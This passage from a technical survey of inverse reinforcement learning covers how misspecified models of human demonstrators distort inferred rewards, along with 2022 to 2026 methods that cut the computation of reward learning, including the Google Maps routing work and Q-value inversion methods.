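Hong and colleagues also give conditions under which a better model does guarantee a better reward. Their main condition is strong log-concavity. It requires the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some constant $c$. Evidence then points to a single best set of parameters, with no second peak elsewhere. Under this condition, and assuming that the data determine the reward uniquely, their bound is

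$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred value, $\theta^*$ the true one, and the average on the right runs over the states the person visits.

Let $D(\theta)$ be the average divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for parameters $\theta$. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the $\tilde\theta$ that minimizes $D$. Because $D$ curves upwards at a rate of at least $c$, moving from $\tilde\theta$ to $\theta^*$ raises it by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. Since $D$ is never negative, this rise cannot exceed $D(\theta^*)$, the error of the model, so $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le 2D(\theta^*)/c$.

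The bound weakens as $c$ gets smaller. In the earlier choice between two routes, a driver takes the riverside road with probability $p=e^w/(1+e^w)$, and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. If the weight can only make $p$ as high as 80 per cent, $c$ is 0.16, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the error in the weight to 0.35. If the weight can make $p$ as high as 99 per cent, $c$ falls to 0.0099 and the limit rises to 1.4. With no limit on the weight, $c$ is zero and the bound places no limit on the error. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most consistent demonstrators, whose strength of preference is hardest to infer from their choices.

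Hong and colleagues also work out how far particular biases can push the divergence. For a person who uses the discount factor $\gamma^*$ when the model assumes $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The formula is reassuring in form, since a smaller mistake gives a smaller limit, but the numbers are not. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 400. A model that simply guesses evenly among four actions never has a divergence above 1.4.

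Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 by 3 grid where going up is the best move when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who goes up could then have either a low or a high value in mind, and a small error in the model of that person might switch the estimate from one to the other.

### Lava, landing pads and ten people

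Hong and colleagues' experiments gave milder results than their worst case. On three small grids, an agent could take a long route past lava to a goal with an unknown reward, or stop early at a waypoint worth 1. The simulated people either underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. The divergence and the error in the inferred reward both grew with the bias, without sudden jumps. The reward error grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

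The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their thrusters, and others had not finished learning the game.

Ten people then played a version with simplified controls. The experimenters knew where the pad was, so they knew the true reward, which is usually unknown in studies of human preferences. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed competent play would infer the wrong position for the pad. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the ten players and used it as the human policy. They then gave the observer models that mixed near-optimal play with this human policy in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank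 as the human policy's share of the mixture grew.

This supports the idea that better models give better rewards, but the test was easy. The observer had to infer only one number, and each improved model was built to include more of the correct one. A psychologist improving a model of human error can't mix in the correct model, and might fix one bias while leaving another that had been cancelling it out.

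### Wrong about the options, or about the audience

The errors so far concern how a person chooses, but an observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) found that some mistakes about the options do no harm on average, while others lead a robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

Suppose a pedestrian can take a main road with a noise level of 6 or walk beside a motorway with a noise level of 9, and takes the main road. The observer initially thinks each unit of noise is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1 to the pedestrian. With a $\beta$ of 1, the choice makes a dislike of noise 20 times as likely as a liking for it. Now suppose the observer believes that the pedestrian could also have taken a footpath with a noise level of 1, but a fence blocks it. Someone who dislikes noise would almost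 certainly have taken the footpath if it were open, so the observer now concludes that a liking for noise is 7 times as likely as a dislike. The Boltzmann-rational model still describes the pedestrian's rationality exactly, and the error comes from the observer's false belief about the available routes. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues as showing that this kind of error can be catastrophic.

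People may also behave differently because they know that a machine is learning from them. A literal demonstrator simply pursues a goal, while a pedagogic demonstrator picks actions to make the goal clear. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which kind is safer for a robot to assume.

In a simple example, a person is walking either to a cafe due north or to a library to the north-east, with equal probability. A literal walker heading for the library starts north half the time and east half the time, since both routes are equally short. A pedagogic walker heading for the library always starts east, because that rules out the cafe. After the first step, a robot can guess the destination or wait. A correct guess gives both of them a reward of 1, a wrong guess gives −3, and waiting gives 0.

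If the walker starts north, a robot that assumes a literal walker assigns the cafe twice the probability of the library, and waits. A robot that assumes a pedagogic walker assigns the cafe a probability of 1 and names it. The average payoffs are as follows.

| | Robot assumes literal | Robot assumes pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Walker is literal | 0.25 | 0 |
| Walker is pedagogic | 0.5 | 1 |

The robot does best when it correctly assumes that the walker is teaching and worst when it assumes this wrongly. It earns nothing on average when it mistakes a literal walker for a teaching one, compared with 0.5 when it makes the opposite mistake. Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake is at least as bad as the second in any game where person and robot share the payoff. A teaching person chooses the actions that work best on a literal-minded robot, so that robot does at least as well with them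 as with a literal person. A robot that assumes a literal person also interprets a literal person at least as well as any other robot does. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data supported the theorem and showed that interpreting people as teachers is sensitive to errors about how people teach.

### What each standard model tolerates

An experiment can only sample a few errors. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead derived exact conditions on the demonstrator for each standard model. As before, the observer assumes the rule $f$, the person really follows the rule $g$, and an algorithm with unlimited data returns a reward $R$ with $f(R)=g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

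- Whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
- Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can also produce, so the data never look impossible to the observer.
- Whenever $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the two rewards are equivalent, so the model works when it is correct.
- The rules $f$ and $g$ differ.

Two rewards are equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same optimal policies in the given environment, and in a strong sense if they rank all policies there in the same order. The strong sense matters when the planner might not reach the optimum, since two rewards can share the same best policy but rank different policies second.

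Suppose the person acts on the reward $R$ exactly as the model would act on some altered reward $t(R)$. The algorithm then returns $t(R)$, or a reward it cannot distinguish from $t(R)$, so the error is harmless only if $t(R)$ is always equivalent to $R$. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with a $\beta$ of 2 behaves like one with a $\beta$ of 1 whose rewards are twice as large. Doubling every reward leaves the order of all policies unchanged, so a wrong $\beta$ does no harm even in the strong sense. Skalse and Abate prove that every tolerable error amounts to replacing $R$ with an equivalent reward, which lets them list all the tolerable errors.

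| Assumed model | The reward has the right optimal policies if the person | The reward ranks all policies correctly if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | takes every optimal action and no others | – |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any $\beta$ |
| Soft-optimal | meets a condition with no simple description | is soft-optimal, with any weight on the entropy bonus |

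The optimality model is not robust to any error about how the demonstrator behaves. Even when the demonstrator is optimal, the model does not determine how suboptimal policies rank, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust in the weak sense. A driver who is careful at junctions and careless on the motorway does not fit any single $\beta$, but still takes the best action more often than any other. With enough data, the model recovers a reward with the right optimal policies for such a driver. It can still fail in the strong sense. Suppose three routes are worth 3, 2 and 0 to someone who takes them 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, perhaps taking the worst route out of habit from an old job. The model ranks the best route first but the worst one second. If roadworks close the best route, a planner using the learned reward will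 choose the worst route over the better one that remains.

Confusing the two noisy models with each other can also cause a mistake about the optimum. Suppose one turning leads to a single route worth 1 and another leads to two routes worth 0.5 each. A soft-optimal driver values the second turning at $0.5+\log 2$, or 1.19, because it keeps two options open, and takes it 55 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that the driver is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the routes beyond the second turning are better, so an assistant will choose one of them and get 0.5 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate's condition for the Boltzmann-rational model excludes soft-optimal demonstrators because the action they take most often is not always the best one under the reward alone.

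### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even in the weak sense. The only exceptions are environments where the agent's actions don't affect its next state, so the discount factor cannot matter. Skalse and Abate call the discount factor result surprising, since researchers usually choose the value somewhat arbitrarily.

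The proof uses potential-based shaping. Under all three models, the observer cannot distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it. This is harmless only at the discount factor used to construct the shaping terms, because only there do they cancel. In the corridor, assume a discount factor of 0.9 and give B a potential of −1,000 and the other cells a potential of zero. Shaping then adds a reward of −900 for entering B and 1,000 for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the 1,000 is worth 900 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel. At 0.95 it is worth 950, so every visit to B yields a net reward of 50. The reward in C is worth at most 20 in total at this discount factor, so the best policy is to keep stepping in and out of B for ever.

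An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't tell this reward from the true one, but a planner that uses it with a discount factor of 0.95 behaves absurdly. Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't help, because a larger potential makes up for the smaller difference.

The argument about dynamics is similar. If the observer believes that an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 for those outcomes look the same as rewards of zero. If the real odds are 51 to 49 in favor of the better outcome, the rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 average 20.

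In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate quantify how bad this ambiguity can be. They measure the distance between two rewards by removing any difference due to shaping or to moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, then scaling both rewards to the same size. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1, its maximum, if they are exact opposites after this adjustment. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other loses little, and a large distance guarantees that the loss can be large. They prove that for any difference in the discount factor or the dynamics, however slight, the rewards consistent with a given policy include pairs at a distance of 1 or arbitrarily close to it.

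Skalse and Abate also use this measure to criticize Hong and colleagues, who compared reward parameters by ordinary distance. Doubling a large reward moves it far by that distance but changes no decision. A tiny reward is close to its negative, even though the two rank behaviors in opposite order. The objection applies more to the general bound than to the experiments, where placing a landing pad slightly too far left is a small error. Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition and point out that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds.

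### Imitation and recovery under a wrong model

The worst cases depend on rewards that few algorithms would return. No sensible prior gives much weight to a potential of −1,000 in the middle of a corridor, and an algorithm biased towards small or sparse rewards would not select it. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can remove a negative result. For example, if only a single transition carries reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Hong and colleagues restricted the reward to one parameter, which probably explains much of the difference between their smooth curves and the theorems. The theorems show that the data and the demonstrator model do not rule out these worst cases by themselves, so any protection has to come from the observer's assumptions about the reward.

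Restricting the reward also has a drawback. A model with only a few features often can't reproduce a biased person's behaviour exactly, and the theorem that makes the Boltzmann-rational model seem robust applies only when the observer's model can. Even a perfect fit can be wrong, as it was in the treat-and-meal example, where the model had a single unknown value.

A wrong model matters much less for imitation. If the algorithm finds a reward with $f(R)=g(R^*)$, then running the assumed rule $f$ on that reward reproduces the person's behaviour, even if $f$ is a bad description of how they reached it. Even optimal planning with the learned reward can be safe in the original environment. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor and the planner uses the same wrong value, the errors cancel, and the planner takes whichever action the person took most often. The wrong model causes problems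 when someone corrects the discount factor, changes the environment or gives the reward to a different planner, which are the usual reasons for wanting a reward.

According to the theorems, a wrong noise level is harmless when recovering a reward, and uneven noise leaves the optimal policies intact as long as the best action stays the most frequent. Inference with the Boltzmann-rational model fails when a habit makes a worse action the most frequent, and it can fail when the model is wrong about how far ahead the person looks or how they think the world works. These errors are hard to detect when all the data come from one environment. For example, different discount factors fit Rust's bus records almost equally well.

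## 2022 to 2024: making each inner solution cheaper

Solving the forward problem can take a lot of computation even when the learner knows the dynamics, as with a road map. When it doesn't know them, it also has to explore, and each try takes time on a robot or in a simulator. GAIL and the other methods that alternate small policy and reward updates still need this exploration, but spread it over many rounds. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tried to reduce either the computation or the exploration.

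### How bad exploration can get

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that last a fixed number of steps $T$, called the horizon, and treat IRL as a game between two players:

$$\min_\pi\max_f\ J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f).$$

One player picks a reward $f$ that maximizes how far the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ outperforms the learner's policy $\pi$, and the other picks $\pi$ to close that gap. In standard IRL, the second player searches for the best policy under the rewards chosen so far, always starting from the task's usual starting state.

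The worst case is a tree in which the learner takes one of $|A|$ branches at each of $T$ steps and cannot go back. The demonstrator always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward gives 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. Until the learner reaches that leaf, it gets no information about where to go next, so it may have to visit all $|A|^T$ leaves. With four actions and 40 steps, that is about $10^{24}$. Swamy and colleagues prove that standard IRL can need on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions to get within half of the best possible return.

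Yet a program could reach the right leaf of this tree without any practice by copying the demonstrator's moves. Standard IRL needs an exponential amount of search because it uses the demonstrations only to choose the reward and ignores them when looking for a good policy.

### Starting where the demonstrator has been

Swamy and colleagues therefore also use the demonstrations as a list of places to practise. Their algorithm MMDP, short for moment matching by dynamic programming, works backwards from the end of the task:

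1. Put the learner in states that the demonstrator visited at the last step, try random actions there, and choose a policy for that step alone.
2. Go back one step. Put the learner in states that the demonstrator visited then, try random actions, and let the policies already chosen finish the task.
3. Choose the policy for this step that comes closest to the demonstrator's performance under the least favourable reward, and return to step 2 until reaching the start.

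Suppose the reward in the tree is on the demonstrator's leaf. The learner starts one branch short of it and finds the right branch within four tries. Then it starts two branches short, and so on. The whole search takes at most 160 tries and 3,280 steps. If a candidate reward is on some other leaf, the learner will probably miss it, but that does no harm because the learner only has to do as well as the demonstrator.

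In general, each step needs on the order of $T^3|A|^2/\varepsilon^2$ interactions, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here $\varepsilon$ is the training error, which measures how much worse the learner's choice at that step does than the demonstrator's over the rest of the task, divided by $T$. All $T$ steps together need about $T^4|A|^2/\varepsilon^2$ interactions, which is polynomial in the horizon.

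However, an average training error of $\varepsilon$ can reduce the learner's reward by as much as $\varepsilon T^2$. To hold the guaranteed loss to 1 over 40 steps, $\varepsilon$ must be 1/1,600. With four actions, the total is then $40^4\times 16\times 1{,}600^2$, or about $10^{14}$ interactions, ten billion times fewer than $10^{24}$. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the best return in the tree is only 1, and holding the loss to a half raises the smaller figure to $4\times10^{14}$. Neither number is practical, since even $10^{14}$ interactions would take a robot more than 160,000 years at 20 actions a second. For tasks shorter than 19 steps, the exponential formula gives the smaller number. The result is useful for showing how the number of interactions grows with the horizon, not for predicting running time.

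### Why the errors compound

The factor of $T^2$ arises because the learner practises from states it might never reach by itself. Suppose a task has 40 steps, and the learner walks off a cliff 40 per cent of the time at the first step but behaves perfectly from any later state on the demonstrator's path. Its training error is 0.4 at the first step and zero at the other 39, which averages 0.01. But every real run begins at the first step. If a fall adds 1 to the loss at each of the 40 steps, the average loss is 16, which is $0.01\times40^2$. Swamy and colleagues use a similar example to show that their bound cannot be improved. A learner that always practises from the real start faces the cliff in every run, so its measured error is 0.4, and the loss of 16 is only $T$ times that.

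Behavioural cloning, which copies actions directly, has the same worst case and needs no practice, but practice gives the learner information about its own later mistakes. In another example from Swamy and colleagues, an agent moves along a corridor with three rows and must stay out of the bottom one, while the demonstrator always keeps to the middle. If the learner's policy for the second step slips down a row 40 per cent of the time, cloning goes straight ahead at the first step, as the demonstrator did, and ends up in the bottom row on 40 per cent of runs. MMDP has already tried out the faulty second step, so it moves up a row first, and a slip then only returns it to the middle.

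### Mixing the two kinds of start

FILTER, the practical algorithm from Swamy and colleagues, starts each practice run in a demonstrated state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise starts it in the usual way. It is close to standard IRL at $\alpha=0$ and uses only demonstrated states as starting points at $\alpha=1$. Its loss is at most the smaller of $\bar\varepsilon T^2$ and $\bar\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}T$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ and $\bar\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ are average errors over the two kinds of start. This guarantee is limited because training on a mixture of starts does not ensure that either error is small. Swamy and colleagues say that proving more is difficult.

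The experiments compared FILTER with a version of GAIL that included several later improvements, using three simulated walking or hopping bodies and two tasks in which a four-legged "ant" crosses a large maze. On the walking tasks, the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because cloning already matches the demonstrator when nothing disturbs it. FILTER found good policies with significantly fewer interactions on four of the five tasks. Starting half the runs in demonstrated states worked best for walking, perhaps because the learner has to accelerate from rest before it can match the demonstrator's gait. In the mazes, where exploration is harder, starting every run in a demonstrated state worked best.

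Besides using restarts, the learner in the mazes began with a policy cloned from the demonstrations and kept training on the demonstrator's data alongside its own. The baseline also had the cloned policy and the demonstrator's data, so the comparison is fair, but FILTER scored zero on the same mazes in later tests without that data. Restarts also require a simulator that can jump to any chosen state, since nobody can place a real robot in mid-stride at the demonstrator's speed.

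### Training on the demonstrator's data

Those later tests come from *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), who wanted the savings without the restarts. They start from the observation that the learner never needs the best policy for a candidate reward. In an example adapted from theirs, a tree has four leaves. The demonstrator's leaf is always worth 1, and each candidate reward makes one of the other three worth 2. A learner looking for the best policy must search for the leaf worth 2, and each time it finds that leaf, the reward moves to another and the search starts again. If the learner only has to match the demonstrator, it can go to the leaf worth 1 and stay there.

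Ren and colleagues prove that this is enough. Suppose that over $N$ rounds the learner trails the demonstrator by $e$ on average, each time under the reward chosen for that round. Standard methods for choosing the rewards ensure that no single fixed reward would have revealed a much larger average gap. As long as the true reward $R^*$ is among the candidates, it is one of those fixed rewards, so

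$$J(\pi_E,R^*)-J(\bar\pi,R^*)\ \le\ e+\delta_N,$$

where $\bar\pi$ uses the policy of a randomly chosen round and $\delta_N$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Any reinforcement learning method that keeps up with the demonstrator can therefore serve as the inner loop.

The algorithm HyPE fits its Q-function to a mixture of the demonstrator's steps and the learner's own. The demonstrator's steps show where the reward is, so the learner doesn't have to find it by chance. A second version, HyPER, learns a model of the dynamics from both kinds of data and restarts the learner in demonstrated states inside that model, where it can start from any state. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a related approach that keeps the search close to the data by giving low values to unfamiliar behaviour.

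On four simulated bodies, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, Ren and colleagues gave every method 64 demonstrations. HyPE and HyPER approached the demonstrator's performance with fewer interactions than the other methods, including FILTER, and their lead was larger on the harder bodies. HyPER needed only 150,000 steps in the environment, while the methods without a dynamics model ran for a million. In the ant mazes, HyPE made some progress but overtook behavioural cloning only when Ren and colleagues added real restarts. HyPER overtook cloning without real restarts. However, HyPE's guarantee holds only for problems with a particular mathematical structure, and HyPER's loss includes the error of its dynamics model multiplied by the square of the horizon.

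### When the learner can't do what the demonstrator does

All these guarantees assume that the learner could in principle carry out the demonstrator's policy. In *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2024) concluded that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can have both polynomial exploration and errors that do not compound in the worst case.

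The proof uses a theorem by Jia and colleagues. For tasks with $T$ steps and two actions, the theorem shows that there are sets of up to $2^T$ policies, and environments to match, for which a learner restricted to the set needs about as many queries as it has policies to find a nearly optimal one. The demonstrator's policy is not in the set. With 40 steps, the learner can need about $10^{12}$ queries. The theorem holds even if the learner knows the true reward and can ask for the demonstrator's Q-value in any state. An IRL algorithm has less information than this, because it has only recorded actions.

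Espinosa Dice and colleagues also give a condition under which both goals are possible. Their algorithm, a variant of MMDP, loses at most

$$T^2\varepsilon+T\varepsilon_\Pi+T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}}$$

after $n$ rounds with $|\mathcal R|$ candidate rewards and unlimited demonstrations. More practice reduces the first term and more rounds reduce the last. The middle term is fixed by the learner's design. The quantity $\varepsilon_\Pi$ measures how far the learner's policies fall short of choosing the best action in every demonstrated state, under the least favourable reward. If it stays constant as tasks get longer, the middle term grows only in proportion to the horizon. But rewards here are at most 1 per step, so no policy can lose more than $T$ in total, and the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is well below 1.

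The same group returned to the problem in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). "Misspecification" here means that the learner cannot reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, not that an observer has the wrong model of the demonstrator. For example, a humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get there, so practising from that point is wasted effort. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose adding starting states from other recordings, such as the robot's own clumsy attempts, while still learning the reward from the demonstrator alone. They prove that the benefit depends on how well the starting states cover the states that the learner's best achievable policy would visit.

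### Planning only a few steps ahead

A program that can simulate the dynamics can also save computation by planning fewer steps ahead. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) applies this idea to continuous control, without computing a policy for the whole state space. At each time step, the algorithm simulates a batch of random $K$-step action sequences and gives more weight to those with higher total reward under the current reward function. It then compares the weighted sequences with $K$-step segments of the demonstrations, adjusts the reward function and moves forward one step.

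The choice of $K$ matters a lot. Xu and colleagues tried three values on the hopper task, which lasts 1,000 steps. The demonstrator's average score on this task was 3,222.

| Steps planned ahead | Final score | Interactions needed to pass 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | Never passed it |
| 20 | 3,072 | Under 1 million |
| 100 | 3,083 | Over 10 million |

Without noise, the method performed about as well as f-IRL, a leading alternative, on four tasks and much better on two. On a car-racing game with images as input, it earned 40 per cent of the demonstrator's score, compared with 9 per cent for f-IRL. Its lead widened when Xu and colleagues added noise to the demonstrator's controls. That test favoured their method, which assumes this kind of noise, and they acknowledge that real human errors have more structure.

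A short planning horizon also changes the demonstrator model. In the three-cell corridor, suppose the program plans only one cell ahead. A reward in C then can't account for a step from A to B, so the program must infer a higher reward for B than for A. If someone then puts a wall between B and C, a planner using this reward will go to B and stay there, although the demonstrator had no interest in B. Xu and colleagues raise the same concern, that local planning may tie the learned reward to the planner that produced it, and leave transfer to other planners as an open question.

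### Reshaping the reward to make planning easier

Potential-based shaping can shorten planning without changing which policy is best. The best potential is the optimal value function. In the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal values are 8.1, 9 and 10. With these values as potentials, the reward is 0 for every step to the right, −0.81 for staying in A, −1.71 for going back from B and −0.9 for going back from C. The best action in each state now has the highest immediate reward, so a planner needs to look only one step ahead.

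The difficulty is that one has to solve the forward problem to get these potentials. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, propose a compromise,

$$\Phi(s)=\tfrac12\Bigl[\max_aQ^{\text{rand}}(s,a)+V^*(s)\Bigr],$$

where $Q^{\text{rand}}$ is the Q-function of an agent that acts at random, which is much easier to estimate than $V^*$. The formula minimises a bound on how hard the problem is for common reinforcement learning methods.

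Cooke and colleagues tested the shaped reward on a 5 by 5 grid, averaging over 500 training runs of DQN, which learns a Q-function with a neural network. DQN found the optimal policy faster with the shaped reward than with the original. With a reward learned by maximum-entropy IRL, DQN got stuck before reaching the goal, even though all three rewards had the same optimal policy. The computation needed for an inner solution therefore depends on which of many equivalent rewards the outer loop proposes. But the experiment used the exact $V^*$, computed in advance, and shaped the reward only once. Cooke and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say it does not yet reduce the computation IRL needs.

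### Google Maps

The largest application of these ideas is in route planning, where the dynamics are known, so planning requires only computation. Ziebart and colleagues had modelled Pittsburgh's road network with about 300,000 segments. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) trained on 110 million trips over a worldwide network of 200 million states. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters, including one for every connection in the network.

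Their algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning or RHIP, combines a cheap planner with an expensive one:

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast method for finding shortest paths, to compute the best route to the destination from every road segment.
2. Starting from the values of those routes, run $H$ sweeps of soft value iteration.
3. Predict that the driver chooses at random according to the soft values for $H$ steps, then follows the best route.
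4. Compare the prediction with the real trip and adjust the reward.

With no limit on $H$, the modelled driver is soft-optimal. With $H=1$ the method becomes a form of Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann-rational driver, and with $H=0$ it becomes maximum margin planning. Barnes and colleagues found that $H=10$ trained 70 per cent faster than maximum-entropy IRL and predicted routes most accurately. They suggest that real drivers may compare many routes nearby and think only roughly about the rest of the journey. If so, the planner that needs less computation is also a better model of the demonstrator. The short horizon in the corridor made the model worse, but RHIP differs because it still counts distant rewards, through the routes found in the first step.

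Merging and splitting road segments made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy, and dividing the world into regions allowed parallel training. The final worldwide model still took 1.4 years of graphics processor time, spread over a large cluster.

The measure of success was the share of trips that exactly matched the suggested route. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8 per cent with Google's hand-tuned costs to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, a relative gain of 24.1 per cent. The two-wheeler results come from a test in nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data did not exist.

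Most of this gain came from the size of the reward model, and little came from the new algorithm. In the nine areas, RHIP matched 50.3 per cent of driving trips, and the best earlier IRL method with the same kind of reward model matched 50.1. With a simple linear reward, RHIP matched only 45.5. RHIP's inner loop needs less computation, which helped make a model of that size practical to train.

Some of the learned rewards correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes an example in Nottingham, where Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate that almost never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned to favour the gated segment, which improves the suggested route. The trips also came from people using navigation at the time, so some of them may have been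 following Google's suggestions rather than their own preferences.

Because a learned reward, unlike a policy, serves every destination, Google can compute it once, store it and run a fast search for each request. During training, however, the system must run Dijkstra's algorithm and the soft sweeps for each trip in a batch, and repeat them after the reward changes. Each time the reward changes, FILTER and HyPE must also train the policy again, and Xu and colleagues' algorithm must simulate new action sequences. These methods save computation by solving an easier forward problem, while another line of work tries to eliminate the inner loop.

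## 2021 to 2026: recovering the reward without the inner loop

Most of the methods so far begin with a candidate reward and work out how a demonstrator would behave under it. From 2021, several groups worked in the opposite direction, from Q-values to rewards, because it takes far less computation. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the soft Bellman equation, $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\text{soft}}(s')$, connects the two. An algorithm that knows $R$ and wants $Q_{\text{soft}}$ has the unknown on both sides, because $V_{\text{soft}}$ depends on $Q_{\text{soft}}$, and must sweep through the states many times. An algorithm that knows $Q_{\text{soft}}$ and wants $R$ only has to rearrange:

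$$R(s,a)=Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\sum_b e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s',b)}.$$

In the three-cell corridor, with a reward of 1 in C and a discount factor of 0.9, the soft values of A, B and C are 11.12, 11.91 and 13.05. Staying in C has a Q-value of 12.75. Subtracting the discounted value of C, $0.9\times13.05=11.75$, leaves the true reward of 1. On the 128 by 128 grid, doing this for every state and action takes about 330,000 operations, roughly as many as one sweep, compared with 380 million for planning.

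Every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward, and Kang proves that every reward has exactly one table of soft Q-values. An algorithm can therefore search over Q-values without missing any reward.

However, behaviour does not fully determine the Q-values. A soft-optimal demonstrator's choice probabilities give $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s)$, which fixes only the differences between actions in the same state. Adding a number $b(s)$ to all the Q-values in state $s$ leaves behaviour unchanged but alters the reward by potential-based shaping. A method that inverts the equation therefore still has to choose an offset for each state without any information from the demonstrations.

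### IQ-Learn

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues published in 2021, trains a single network to represent the Q-function. The network supplies a policy through the choice probabilities and a reward through the inverted equation, so there is no separate reward to update. As Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, write it, the objective apart from a regularisation term is

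$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\bigl[Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V_Q(s')\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\bigl[V_Q(s_0)\bigr],\qquad V_Q(s)=\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

The first term is the total implied reward along the demonstrator's path. The second is the most any agent could earn from the starting state, including the entropy bonus.

Along a path, the value subtracted at one step can be grouped with the Q-value at the next, so the expression simplifies to the discounted sum of $Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)$, where each difference equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Without its regularisation term, IQ-Learn therefore maximises the probability of the demonstrated actions, as behavioural cloning does. This is a reasonable aim for imitation, but it means that only the regularisation term determines the offsets $b(s)$.

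Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) object in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that IQ-Learn's reward transfers poorly because its Q-function depends on the dynamics and does not strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Going right from B has a high Q-value only because it leads to C. The inverted equation removes this dependence completely if the Q-values are exact, but it computes each reward as a small difference between large numbers. If the network overestimates the value of C by 5 per cent, or 0.65, the implied reward for stepping from B to C is wrong by 0.59, when the true rewards are only 0 and 1. The problem gets worse as the discount factor approaches 1, because the values grow while the rewards stay the same size.

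### ValueWalk

The same inversion helps Bayesian IRL, which needs Q-values for every reward it considers. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, proposes a reward and then plans to find them. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose the Q-values instead. Their method, ValueWalk, assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, so the inversion subtracts the discounted value of the best next action rather than a soft value. For a finite problem with known dynamics, each step works as follows:

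1. Propose a table of Q-values.
2. Compute the reward it implies.
3. Use the reward to evaluate the prior, and the Q-values to evaluate how probable the demonstrated actions are.
4. Accept or reject the Q-values and the reward together.

These calculations are simple and, with a smooth approximation to the maximum, differentiable. The sampler can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose distant but still probable points. PolicyWalk takes small random steps, so its successive samples are very similar.

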